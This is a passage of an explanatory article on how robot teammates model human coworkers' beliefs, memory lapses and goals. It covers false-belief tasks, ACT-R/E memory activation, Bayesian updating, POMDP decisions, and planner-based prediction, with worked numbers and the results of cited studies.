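# Theory of mind in robot teammates: adapting to differences among human workers

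## What does it mean for a robot to model a coworker's mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. Psychologists study it in children and animals. Engineers in human-robot collaboration, where people and robots share a task, try to build a version of it into a robot so that it can adapt its behaviour to the person it works with.

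A patrol scenario from the US Naval Research Laboratory gives a simple case. In 2013 Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, in *ACT-R/E*, described a robot and a human teammate with orders to patrol the south area once they finish where they are. Shortly after the start, new orders come in: go west instead. The two finish the current area, and the human sets off to the south. At least five explanations fit what the robot's sensors pick up, and they call for different responses:

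- She never heard the new order. The robot should pass it on in full.
- She heard it and forgot. A short reminder is enough.
- She has another goal, such as fetching a torch she left in the south area. The robot can start on the west area alone.
- She cannot do the new task. Suppose the west area lies up a ladder and she has injured her knee. A reminder is useless to her, and the robot should offer to take the west area itself.
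- She is going west after all, by a route that begins southward. The robot should say nothing and carry on.

In the laboratory version, the worker had forgotten, and the robot reminded her. A robot that objected to every departure from the plan would have done equally well there, and it would also help the worker who never heard the order. In the other three cases, it would bother someone who had made no mistake.

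### Where the differences come from

Human variability means differences in behaviour between workers, or in one worker over time, that come from differing knowledge, goals, abilities, memory or choices. *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011), the paper behind the patrol work, covers two sources. People know and believe different things, and people with the same knowledge and beliefs can still take different paths. The roundabout route west is an example of the second. Ability is another source. In *Predicting Individual Human Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, Kolb, Ravichandar and Chernova (2021) criticize most work on dividing tasks between people and robots for ignoring differences in ability and planning for an average person. An average poorly predicts what the worker with the injured knee can do.

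Some of this variability is between workers, who differ in how well they know the building and how much they can lift. A robot can learn such facts once, store them for each worker and update them occasionally. Other differences arise within one worker during a shift, as she tires, learns the task, changes her mind or forgets an instruction. A stored profile doesn't help with these, so the robot has to keep updating its estimate while they work.

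The same person can change quickly, for example by forgetting. The Naval Research Laboratory's robot software draws on ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that gives every memory an activation value. The value is higher when the person has used the memory often or recently, and when something in the surroundings calls it up. It also includes a little random noise. A worker who has just repeated "west" to herself will probably recall it, but after a distraction she may not.

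Trafton and colleagues tested whether a robot could use this theory to detect a lapse as it happened. They had 39 people retell a memorised story, interrupting half of them, and built a model that reproduced how often the interrupted ones lost their place. Then 22 new participants told the story to a robot. For eleven of them, the robot ran the model and repeated the speaker's last words whenever the model predicted that the speaker had lost their place. The robot helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms. The other eleven got no help, but when the researchers later ran the model on their sessions, it identified over 70 percent of those who had needed help, with no false alarms. The groups were small, and the study covered only one task and one kind of lapse. Still, the robot was estimating a mental state, which no camera could record, and its estimates were mostly right.

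### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

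Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, which involved a box weighed down with cement blocks. They granted that this result alone was not conclusive. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done, which they called empathy. They proposed testing whether her choices changed with the actor. If they did, empathy could not be the explanation.

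The same test separates two designs for a robot. The first predicts what a coworker will do by computing what the robot itself would do from where the coworker stands. Kennedy and Trafton did this for a simulated warehouse guard in *Using Simulations to Model Shared Mental Models*. This approach takes little extra work because the robot already has the decision rules. Without further adjustment, however, it makes the same prediction for every person standing in the same spot, so it misses the differences between workers that matter here. The second design keeps a separate record of what each worker believes, wants and can do.

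A belief is easiest to tell apart from the facts when it is wrong. A false belief is one that does not match the world, and Wimmer and Perner built an experiment around it in 1983. The version that became standard, according to Bloom and German (2000), is a simplification made for children with autism. As Leslie (2000) describes it, it runs like this:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves.
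2. While she is away, Ann moves the marble from the basket to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble actually is. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Ann had left the marble alone, children would give the same answer whether they were thinking about Sally's belief or the marble's location. Leslie points out that predicting where Sally will look requires attributing to her both a belief about where the marble is and a desire to have it. If she no longer wants the marble, we can't use her belief to predict where she will look.

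Most children fail this kind of task at about age three and pass it by about four and a half. A harder variant replaces the marble with a kitten that crawls from one box to the other while the child in the story is out. She returns wanting to put a piece of fish under the empty box. To predict where she will put it, one must work out where she thinks the kitten is and then what she will do because of that mistake. She thinks the kitten is still at the first box, so she will put the fish under the second, where the kitten is now. Trafton and colleagues cite data in which only about a quarter of children aged around four and three quarters predict this correctly. A robot teammate also needs this further step, because a worker's false belief matters to it mainly by affecting what the worker does next.

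Failing the false-belief task does not prove that a child lacks the idea of belief. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, realize that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. Engineers have to build the same abilities into a robot. It needs perception good enough to register who was in the room, a memory of where objects used to be, and a record of each person's beliefs, separate from its own map of the world.

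The patrol case is harder for a robot than the Sally case. Sally was absent when the marble moved, so a robot could work out her belief from a record of what she saw. The patrolling human received the new order. A robot that tracked only what the human saw and heard would assume she knew about the order, and it couldn't explain why she walked south unless it also allowed for forgetting.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and what a team has in common

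"The next area is south" is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about another agent's belief, such as what the worker thinks the robot knows. People can nest beliefs further, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit at about four steps.

*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) sorts robots by how much they model. The simplest react to what they sense. Goal-based robots also model the world and how their actions change it. "Proactive" robots add a model of their teammates' goals, capabilities, preferences and knowledge. "Social" robots add the teammates' model of the robot, including what they expect of it and how far they trust it.

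Their example is an imagined search of a damaged building by two pairs, each with one human and one robot. One robot moves a heavy object out of a doorway because its model of its partner includes what she can lift. When she finds a victim, the robot's record shows that she needs a medical kit and does not know where one is, so it leaves its own kit on her likely path and tells her. Later, a third area needs searching, but both humans are busy. They are right about the building, but each wrongly assumes that the other plans to search the area. It would go unsearched if the robot did not take it on and announce that it had.

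Those two humans briefly lacked a shared mental model, which is the understanding of the task and of one another that team members have in common. Kennedy and Trafton take from earlier research on human teams the view that a good member knows the task, their own capabilities and those of their teammates. Theory of mind differs from a shared mental model because it is a capacity of one member, who can use it to notice that the team's shared model has broken down. On patrol, the robot's plan is to go west and the human's is to go south. The robot notices the mismatch by attributing the belief "south" to her, and the reminder corrects it.

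Sharing everything would be a mistake, however. Chakraborti and colleagues note that people can only take in so much. In their story, the robot borrows equipment from the other pair without telling its own partner, because her workload is high and she does not need to know.

### How the idea reached robotics

In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2002), Scassellati proposed building robots based on two accounts of how children develop theory of mind. Leslie's account has separate mechanisms for understanding physical objects, goal-directed action and beliefs. Baron-Cohen's starts with one detector for self-propelled motion and another for eyes, then adds a mechanism for noticing that two people are attending to the same thing, and finally one for understanding beliefs. Both accounts appealed to Scassellati because they divide a vague ability into parts that an engineer can build and test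 one at a time.

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) reports that researchers generally regard the work on Cog, a humanoid torso at MIT, as the first systematic attempt to bring theory-of-mind models into robotics. Jung argues, however, that much social interaction needs no inference about hidden states. Cog did not attribute beliefs to anyone. It could direct its attention to colour, movement and skin tones, and could find faces and eyes. Software for telling living things from objects by their motion was still being developed.

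### Predicting movement and attributing mental states

Many robots predict what people will do without representing anything about their minds. A robot crossing a factory floor can project a worker's path a few seconds ahead and steer around it. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) distinguish this motion prediction, which forecasts positions and trajectories, from inferring intentions and goals, which nobody can observe. They find that designers seldom model intentions in navigation, where the robot only has to avoid people or stay near them.

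On patrol, a motion predictor would correctly forecast that the human is about to arrive in the south area. But it would make the same forecast whether she had forgotten the order, never heard it or gone for her torch, because her movements are the same in all three cases. To choose between reminding her, briefing her fully and saying nothing, the robot needs a variable that can differ even when her movements don't. For a machine, "attributing a mental state" only has to mean keeping such a variable. It could be an entry such as "worker believes: next area is south", which the robot stores separately from the actual orders and uses to predict what she will do.

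In practice, inferring a person's goal and predicting their movement overlap. Hoffman and colleagues describe one system that infers the goal first and uses it to predict the person's path, and another that classifies the movement first and infers the goal from it.

### Weighing the explanations: Bayes' rule

If several hidden causes fit one action, the robot needs a way to rank them. Bayes' rule is the standard one. It starts from how probable each hypothesis was beforehand (the prior), multiplies that by how probable the observed action would be if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

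P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot considers two hypotheses about the patrolling human, that she has forgotten the change or that she remembers it. Before she moves, it gives them probabilities of 10 and 90 percent. It expects a 90 percent chance that she will head south if she has forgotten, and a 5 percent chance that she will do so as a detour if she remembers. She heads south. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of that move gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for forgetting and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for remembering, so forgetting is now twice as likely as remembering, at about 67 percent. Then she walks past the last corridor that leads west. If a forgetful worker does this 90 percent of the time and a detouring one 10 percent, updating from the new prior of 67 percent raises the probability that she has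 forgotten to about 95 percent.

The priors and likelihoods can differ between workers, so the robot can draw different conclusions from the same step. For a colleague who forgets only one order in a hundred, the first turn south would raise the probability of forgetting to just 15 percent, and the detour would remain the better explanation. The priors and likelihoods are also the method's main weakness, because a designer often has to guess them, and a cause that nobody listed can never receive any probability.

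### Choosing what to do: the POMDP

The robot needs more than a posterior to decide whether to speak. Many researchers make this decision with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way to plan when part of the situation, such as a person's goal, is hidden. The designer specifies the possible states, the robot's actions, how each action is likely to change the state, what the robot will observe, and how good or bad each outcome is. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the robot cannot observe the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the best expected result.

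Here is the patrol as a very small POMDP, again with invented scores. If the robot asks, it loses two points for the interruption and then does the right thing.

| Robot's action | If she forgot | If she remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her | +10 | −8 |
| Stay silent | −6 | 0 |
| Ask where she is going | +8 | −2 |

After the first turn south, the chance that she has forgotten is 67 percent. A reminder is then worth 0.67 × 10 − 0.33 × 8, or about 4 points, and a question is worth about 4.7, so the robot asks. After the missed corridor, the chance rises to 95 percent. A reminder is now worth about 9 points and a question about 7.5, so the robot reminds her. With these scores, it stays silent whenever the chance that she has forgotten is below 12.5 percent. A question is useful only for the information it brings, so a robot whose planning method treats the most likely hypothesis as certain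 has no reason to ask one.

With a full POMDP, the robot can also plan several steps ahead. It can compare speaking now with waiting to see whether she takes the corridor, and it can account for how a reminder would change what she believes. But the number of states grows quickly with each trait added to the model. Five possible causes, three levels of ability and two of fatigue already make 30 combinations for every position on the map, so researchers usually limit the hidden part of the state to one or two things about the person.

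People also change in response to the robot. A worker who has had ten reminders may stop trying to remember orders, making the robot's estimate of her memory from last week out of date. Hoffman and colleagues observe that inferences about people quickly become outdated because people adapt, and that most robot systems do not adapt in return. A POMDP can track such a change only if its designer included that kind of change in the model.

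## How can a robot explain a coworker's unexpected action?

In the patrol example, a designer had to specify how likely a forgetful worker was to turn south. A robot can also estimate this by simulating the worker's thinking and seeing where the simulated worker goes. From 2007, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory built robots that did this, first to predict a teammate's next move and later to work out why she did something unexpected.

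### Predicting a teammate's choice

Kennedy and Trafton started with a simulated warehouse that a human and a robot guard together. They patrol the perimeter until an alarm sounds, and then they must staff two guard stations, one guard at each, as soon as possible. The guards do not talk to each other. If each goes to the nearest station, they often reach the same one, and one of them has to cross the warehouse to the other station.

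The robot avoids this by imagining itself in the human's place. Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2009), in *"Like-Me" Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics*, describe the steps:

1. The robot makes an imaginary copy of the situation in which the two guards have swapped positions.
2. It sets itself the goal of deciding where to go from there, and runs its own decision rules on the copy.
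3. The rules pick the nearest station, and the robot takes this as the human's choice.
4. It goes to the other station.

In slightly simplified notation, let *c* be the situation and *f* the robot's ordinary way of choosing, here "go to the nearest station". Without the simulation, the robot does *f*(*c*). With it, the robot first computes *f*(*c′*), where *c′* is the situation with the positions swapped, and then applies a second strategy *g* to the situation and the prediction together:

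action = *g*(*c*, *f*(*c′*))

Over 25 simulated runs of each version, the team with the simulating robot filled both stations 3.28 steps sooner on average. In one run without the simulation, both guards headed for station 1. The robot noticed the conflict after five steps and turned round, and the team needed ten steps in all, compared with eight in the paired run with the simulation.

However, the set-up favoured the robot. The simulated human always went to the nearest station, as the robot assumed she would, so its predictions were almost bound to be right. The saving also depends on how far apart the stations are, and Kennedy and colleagues expected it to shrink if the guards could talk or notice a conflict from further away. A robot told only to "go to the station farther from the human" would have made the same choices. The simulation is more general than that instruction, because the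 robot can also use any new decision rule it acquires to predict its teammate. To set up the simulation, Kennedy and Trafton had to supply only a memory of standing in the human's place and one rule to end the simulation.

In *Incorporating Mental Simulation for a More Effective Robotic Teammate*, Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2008) moved the system to a real mobile robot. While patrolling, the robot looked for its teammate every 10 to 15 seconds so that it would know where she was when the alarm went off.

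Besides swapping positions with a simulated teammate, a robot sometimes has to change what that teammate knows. In another demonstration by Kennedy and colleagues, the robot played a low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food with a dominant one, and some of the food was hidden from the dominant chimpanzee. Swapping positions alone would have given the simulated dominant chimpanzee everything the robot knew, including where the hidden food was. The researchers had to remove that food from the simulated chimpanzee's knowledge to reproduce what real chimpanzees do. A robot that can edit a simulated teammate's knowledge can also try different edits to see which one produces an action that surprised it.

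### Memory, rules and noise in ACT-R/E

The robots ran on ACT-R/E, the laboratory's extension of the ACT-R cognitive architecture for robots. A cognitive architecture is a computer program that implements a theory of how human memory, attention and decision-making work together. It provides the general mechanisms, and a researcher adds the facts and rules for a particular task.

ACT-R stores facts separately from if-then rules. A fact might be "the next area is west", and a rule might be "if this area is finished, recall the next one and go there". At each step, the program finds the rules that match the current situation, selects one and carries it out. The rule may move the robot, change its goal or request a fact from memory.

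Whether a request to memory succeeds depends on the fact's activation. Trafton and colleagues explain it as the log-odds that the person will need a fact in the current situation. A fact with low activation takes longer to recall, and if the activation is too low, the person cannot recall it at all. The part of activation that comes from past use is:

activation = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + …)

Each *t* is the time since one occasion when the person heard or used the fact, and *d*, commonly 0.5, sets how quickly memories fade. The full equation also includes the effect of the surroundings and the random noise, whose size depends on a setting, *s*.

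Noise affects the choice of rules as well. Every rule has a utility, an estimate of how useful it will be, and ACT-R adjusts this estimate after rewards and punishments. Usually the matching rule with the highest utility wins, but noise sometimes lets another one through. Belavkin and Ritter (2003) give the chance of selecting rule *i* as:

P(*i*) = e^(*U*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*U*ⱼ/τ), where τ = √2 × *s*

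The paper's example has two rules for reaching a goal worth 20 units of time. One succeeds half the time and takes 5 units, so its utility is 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5. The other succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 10 units, so its utility is 8. With a noise setting of 1.02, the formula gives the better rule about an 89 percent chance of being selected. A person may therefore act differently on two occasions even when they know exactly the same things.

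The original ACT-R could not have controlled a robot on patrol, because its designers wanted to match psychology experiments on a computer screen. It located objects by screen coordinates, and its body consisted only of hands for a keyboard, mouse and joystick. ACT-R/E adds three-dimensional space and a body that matches the robot's own. The robot can then work out that people cannot see what is behind them or behind an obstacle, and tell someone where to find a wrench that only the robot can see.

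### From a surprise to an explanation

Trafton and colleagues consider three ways for a robot to deal with a teammate who does something unexpected. It can assume that she is right, but the team then makes more errors. It can question everything she does, but she may start to ignore it. Or it can try to work out why she did it. Hiatt and colleagues built a system that takes this third approach in 2011.

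Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton (2012), in *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents*, illustrate the method with a fire on board a ship. A sailor called Sunny tells the robot that the fire in compartment A is out but that a new one has started in compartment B. Then Laura arrives and suggests going to A. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts what Laura will do, assuming that she would act as it would if she knew the same things. It would go to B, so it expects her to go to B.
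2. It compares this with what she does. If she had suggested B, it would have carried on. She suggests A, so it looks for an explanation.
3. It sets up several hypothetical models of Laura. A hypothetical model is a candidate account of what a person believes or remembers, which the robot runs to see whether it produces the observed action. In one of them, Laura has not heard Sunny's news.
4. It runs the models and picks the one most likely to lead to what she did. Without the news, the simulated Laura heads for A.
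5. It responds to that cause by telling her that the fire in A is out and that there is a new one in B. She then suggests B, and they leave together.

How sure the robot must be before it responds depends on the task. Hiatt and colleagues give the example of a firefighter who sees signs of a flashover, in which everything combustible in a room ignites at once. The firefighter should get out immediately, but in a less dangerous situation it may be better to check the explanation first.

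The simulation in step 4 builds on *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*, in which Hiatt and Trafton modelled how children learn to pass false-belief tasks. Their program creates a smaller model of the other person and gives it her supposed belief, her goal and access to the program's own rules. The smaller model then returns the action it would take. The smaller model also keeps the activation of each memory, so a simulated worker can have both patrol orders in memory and still recall the wrong one.

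Simulating a coworker lets the robot represent both sources of human variability in the 2011 work. To represent differing beliefs, the robot changes the facts that the simulated worker has or can recall. Laura never received the news, while the patrolling worker received it and forgot. To represent different actions based on the same beliefs, the robot keeps the facts the same and lets the simulated worker select another matching rule, such as one for going west by the southern corridor. Noise in rule selection can also produce a slip, in which the worker remembers the new order but follows the old routine. Trafton and colleagues' approach accounts for both slips and memory lapses, unlike systems that track beliefs without a model of memory.

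### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the patrolling worker heard the old order, "south", three times: 600, 300 and 120 seconds ago. She heard the new one, "west", once, 60 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, the activations are:

South: ln(600^−0.5 + 300^−0.5 + 120^−0.5) = ln(0.190) = −1.66

West: ln(60^−0.5) = ln(0.129) = −2.05

The old order is more active because she heard it more often, although she heard the new one more recently. The robot can turn the difference in activation into a probability using the same formula as for rules, with activations in place of utilities. If *s* is 0.25, then τ is about 0.354, and she recalls the old order about 75 percent of the time.

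Small changes in her last few minutes make a large difference:

| Situation | Activation of "south" | Activation of "west" | Chance that she recalls "south" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds after the new order | −1.49 | −1.15 | 28% |
| 60 seconds after the new order | −1.66 | −2.05 | 75% |
| 60 seconds after, but she repeated "west" to herself 10 seconds ago | −1.66 | −0.81 | 8% |

A reminder helps for the same reason that repeating the order does. If the robot says "west" at the 60-second mark, she has about a 96 percent chance of recalling the new order five seconds later. A minute after the reminder, that chance is back down to 69 percent, so the robot might have to remind her again on a long walk.

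Now she heads south, and the robot has to explain why. A worker who never heard the new order would certainly go south, while one who heard both orders would recall "south" only 75 percent of the time. If the robot picked the model that best predicts her action, as in step 4 above, it would conclude that she never heard the order. To weigh the explanations correctly, it also needs a prior probability for each. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that she missed the message, and a 5 percent chance that she would take the southern detour if she remembered "west". The probability that she forgot is then about 92 percent, compared with 6 percent that she never heard the order and just under 2 percent that she is taking a detour.

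If the robot had instead heard her repeat "west" ten seconds earlier, it could rule out that she missed the message. The probability that she forgot would drop to 64 percent, leaving 36 percent for the detour. With the scores from the earlier POMDP example, a question would now have a higher expected score than a reminder.

These probabilities depend on settings the designer must choose. The web tool *Run ACT-R Simulation* recommends values of *s* from 0.2 to 0.8, and across that range the 75 percent in the example would vary from 80 down to 58. According to the tutorial *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), published descriptions of the architecture differ on how to set the decay rate, *d*, without explaining why. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the 75 percent to 59. The architecture replaces a guess about one worker's behaviour with settings that psychologists have tested on many people,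 but the robot still needs data from the task at hand before anyone should trust its percentages.

### How observers judged the robot

Hiatt and colleagues compared their robot with two simpler ones. The "simple correction" robot pointed out any difference between what the human did and what it expected. The "blindly following" robot assumed the human was right and went along with her. All three used the same hardware, an expressive humanoid.

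Thirty-five people watched videos of the robots working with a human actor in two scenarios, the patrol and an office. Each scenario included two situations in which the human did something unexpected. The viewers ranked the three robots against each other for intelligence and naturalness and also rated each one separately. These are the average scores that Trafton and colleagues report, with standard deviations in brackets:

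| Measure | Theory of mind | Simple correction | Blindly following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, ranking (3 is best) | 2.83 (0.45) | 2.03 (0.51) | 1.14 (0.35) |
| Naturalness, ranking (3 is best) | 2.64 (0.59) | 2.01 (0.69) | 1.34 (0.59) |
| Intelligence, rating (7 is best) | 6.24 (0.97) | 5.00 (1.15) | 2.81 (1.60) |
| Naturalness, rating (7 is best) | 5.67 (1.16) | 4.64 (1.27) | 3.28 (1.70) |

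The theory-of-mind robot ranked first on every measure, and all the differences between robots were statistically significant. Much of the improvement came from simply noticing the problem. Simple correction raised the intelligence rating by 2.19 points over blind following, and adding an explanation raised it by another 1.24. The gains for naturalness were 1.36 and 1.03.

The viewers did not work with the robots. The researchers did not measure team performance, so we cannot conclude from the experiment whether the robot's explanations save time or prevent mistakes. They also wrote the four situations to give the robot an opportunity to use theory of mind. A robot on a real patrol would sometimes pick the wrong explanation and remind someone who had forgotten nothing, and the ratings do not show how people would react to that.

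### A test with interrupted storytellers

The storyteller experiment described earlier did have people interact with a robot. The researchers based its model on a theory of how people remember goals. In the model, a speaker forms a memory marking their place as they tell each part of the story. These markers fade during an interruption. To resume, the simulated speaker tries to recall the most active marker, usually the latest, and continues from there. If they can't recall one, they ask the listener for help. If the listener doesn't help, they keep trying to remember, and as a last resort they start the story over.

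In the first experiment, which involved no robot, the model came within 3 percent of how often people needed help. People who lost their place were more likely to repeat part of the story than to skip ahead, and the model reproduced this pattern. *Building and Verifying a Predictive Model of Interruption Resumption* (Trafton, Jacobs and Harrison, 2012) describes the speakers as using the listener as an extra memory to keep track of their place.

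The 22 people who later told the story to the robot were a reasonable test of whether the model worked for others, because they differed from the first group. Participants in the first experiment were all women, with an average age of 20, while half of the second group were women and the average age was 42. People who got help from the robot found it more natural and more useful than those whose robot stayed silent.

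A silent robot is a weak baseline, though. A robot that repeated the speaker's last words after every interruption would also have helped everyone who needed it, without any model of memory. The model's advantage over such a robot is that it mostly avoids reminding people who remember where they were. The study didn't include a robot that always repeats, so it doesn't show how much this advantage matters to people. The robot in the study also didn't have to choose between explanations, so the results support the memory model that the patrol robot relies on, but not the patrol robot's ability to tell forgetting from a missed message or a detour.

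### The cost of building each model

To use ACT-R/E, a researcher has to write down what people know and which rules they follow for each task, then check the resulting model against human behaviour. Trafton and colleagues point out that such an architecture is a programming language that can, in principle, imitate any behaviour a computer can produce. Researchers can therefore test the individual models they build with it, but not the architecture as a whole. The success of the storytelling model is some evidence for the theory of memory behind it, but a model of a warehouse worker would need its own test.

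Hiatt and Trafton acknowledge that they had to set much of their model of children's development by hand. They set the size of each mental simulation to 1 for an easy version of the kitten task and 3 for the standard version, and admit that the 3 is ad hoc. They also chose how much practice corresponds to a year of a child's life after comparing the model's results with the data. Some of the rules are specific to the task. The model matched the results for real children, but it has so many adjustable parts that Hiatt and Trafton could not rule out that other settings would have matched them equally well.

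Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton warn of another difficulty. A robot soon has too many possible expectations to compute unless something limits its attention to what matters for the task, and they leave it to the developer to set that limit. On patrol, the robot only needs to predict where the worker will go next, but in a busy workshop it could form expectations about every tool and every person, and each surprise could have many causes.

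Some of the work gets faster with practice. Kennedy and colleagues had a robot judge where a box was in relation to a person who might be facing in any of four directions. At first, the robot simulated being in the person's position. Later it could recall its earlier answer, and with more repetition it formed a rule that gave the answer directly. ACT-R estimates that a person would take 5.5 seconds to simulate, 3.8 to recall and 2.3 to use the rule. These fit the times of children aged 7 to 8, children aged 12 to 13 and young adults on a similar task. A robot could save its explanations in the same way and simulate only what it hasn't seen before, but it would still need the hand-written rules to get started.

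*Cognitive Models Of Decision Making Processes For Human-Robot Interaction* presents a general ACT-R model that can reduce that initial effort. It applies to any situation that a designer can express as decision trees. The model would suit the warehouse alarm, where the options are few and known in advance, but would help less with a worker who can improvise.

### When the worker does not think like the robot

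The method starts by assuming that a worker who knew what the robot knows would do what the robot would do. Kennedy and Trafton regard this as a first guess that people refine as they get to know a teammate, but their robot did not refine it. They even gave the simulated human the same walking speed as the robot, a setting they recognised would have to change on real robots.

An experienced patroller might go to the south area first because she knows the western gate stays locked until the hour. If the robot's rules include nothing about gates, none of its hypothetical models of her can explain her choice that way. The models in which she forgot the order or never heard it do allow for her going south, so the robot would mistake a good decision for a lapse and correct her. The robot will make this mistake more often with workers who know more that its rules leave out, so experts may get the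 largest number of unnecessary reminders.

A robot that plays hide and seek has the same limitation, with harmless results. Trafton and colleagues gave it a model of how a child of three and a half learns the game. Children that age hide inside or under things, because hiding behind something would require them to picture it from the seeker's side. When seeking, the robot searched the places where it would have hidden. Adult visitors enjoyed playing against it and tried to trick it, but its model would not have accounted for an adult standing behind a cupboard.

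The method can also fail when the worker reasons the same way the robot does. Suppose station 1 in the warehouse is the nearest to both guards. The robot predicts that the human will go there, so it heads for station 2. If she makes the same prediction about the robot, she also heads for station 2, and they collide. To foresee this, the robot would need a second-order belief about where she expects it to go. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by allowing the robot to simulate only strategies that involve no simulation. Otherwise, the guards could simulate each other's simulations without end.

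A robot can avoid the assumption by basing its expectations on the particular person. Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton built a robot that guards the entrance to a secure area, where employees wear blue badges and visitors wear orange ones. When Laura, an employee, arrives with an orange badge, the robot recalls a typical meeting with her and notices that her badge is usually blue. It then traces both the usual meeting and today's back to a common point, when Laura is getting ready for work. After that point, she remembers her badge in one version and forgets it in the other. The robot suggests that she forgot it, and Laura confirms this. The robot can only do this for someone it has met before, and somebody still had to supply the knowledge of how people get ready for work.

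## How can a robot track what a coworker knows or wrongly believes?

The patrol robot began to reason about its teammate's beliefs only after she had done something unexpected. A robot that keeps track of what a teammate has seen and heard can often act sooner, because it can tell before she sets off that she is about to look in the wrong place.

### A separate record for each person

The robot stores one description of the workplace for itself and another for each person it works with. It keeps them up to date as follows:

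1. At the start, it gives both records the same contents, on the assumption that everyone knows how things stand.
2. When it observes a change, it enters the change in its own record.
3. It works out whether the person saw the change or heard about it. If she did, it enters the change in her record too. Otherwise it leaves her record alone.
4. When she enters a room, it adds whatever she can see there.
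5. It compares the two records. Wherever they differ, she is missing a fact or has a false belief.

Suppose a robot and a worker share a workshop with a parts bin at each end, both with lids. While she is in the storeroom, the robot moves a bracket from bin A to bin B:

| Event | Bracket in the robot's record | Bracket in the worker's record |
|---|---|---|
| She puts the bracket in bin A and leaves | A | A |
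| The robot moves it to bin B | B | A |
| She comes back | B | A |
| The robot tells her | B | B |

This matches the story of Sally's marble, with the robot in Ann's place. If the bins had no lids, the coworker would see the bracket in bin B as she came in, and the robot would correct its record for her in step 4 without anyone speaking.

In 2009, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin described an early implementation on an MIT robot called Leonardo. Leonardo had software that turned sensor readings into beliefs about nearby objects. To model a person, it ran the same software a second time, using only the events that the person could see. In one test, a man saw snacks go into two boxes, and someone swapped the snacks while he was out. He came back and tried to open the box where he had last seen the snack he wanted. A robot that looked only at his movements would have helped him open the wrong box.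 Leonardo used its record of his beliefs to work out which snack he wanted and helped him get it.

A record can also cover more than the locations of objects. The system in *Using human knowledge awareness to adapt collaborative plan generation, explanation and monitoring* (2016) stores what a collaborator knows about the tasks in a shared plan. But all these records are accurate only if people remember what they saw or heard, and the patrolling worker did not.

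### Predicting a teammate's plan

In *Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition* (2014), Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues used an automated planner to predict what a teammate would do, given her beliefs. Such a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Robots normally use one to plan their own actions.

Their robot stores statements of the form bel(*a*, *φ*), meaning that person *a* believes *φ*, and goal(*a*, *φ*, *P*), meaning that *a* wants *φ* with priority *P*. Most of them come from what people say to the robot. To predict a teammate's plan, the robot collects everything it has recorded her as believing:

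Bel*ₐ* = { *φ* : the robot's record contains bel(*a*, *φ*) }

The robot gives the planner the coworker's beliefs as the starting situation, along with her goals and the actions she can take. The planner then returns the plan that would make sense if her beliefs were true.

The example is a search-and-rescue mission in a building with a long hallway. Rooms 1 and 2 are at one end, and rooms 3, 4 and 5 are at the other. A commander in room 3 is about to treat casualties in room 5, and the robot has orders to bring a medical kit to room 1. Rooms 2 and 4 have kits. The planner predicts that the commander will pick up the kit in room 4 on the way to room 5, so the robot goes for the one in room 2.

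In a variation, only the robot has heard about a new kit in room 4, so the commander will walk the length of the hallway to room 2. The robot can avoid a clash by taking the kit from room 4, but it then has to carry it all the way to room 1. Telling the commander about the new kit would save both of them the long walk, but the system doesn't consider telling teammates what they don't know.

Talamadupula and colleagues tested the predictions in 90 simulated cases, varying the kits, their locations and the commander's goals. The robot predicted the right kit in all 90 if the commander preferred to pick one up early in the plan, and in 80 if the commander preferred to do so late. They also counted how often the robot avoided going for the commander's kit, over 120 cases:

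| Robot | Commander picks up a kit early | Commander picks up a kit late |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in room 2, no model of the commander | 55.8% | 47.5% |
| Starts in room 3, no model | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Starts in room 3, with the model | 100% | 91.7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where both robots start in the same room as the commander. The improvement is large, but the commander was also simulated and always followed an optimal plan based on exactly the beliefs the robot had recorded. These results therefore show that the planner works when the record is right. With a real commander the record might be wrong, for example if the commander had spotted the new kit through an open door.

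### Correcting a false belief, or preventing it

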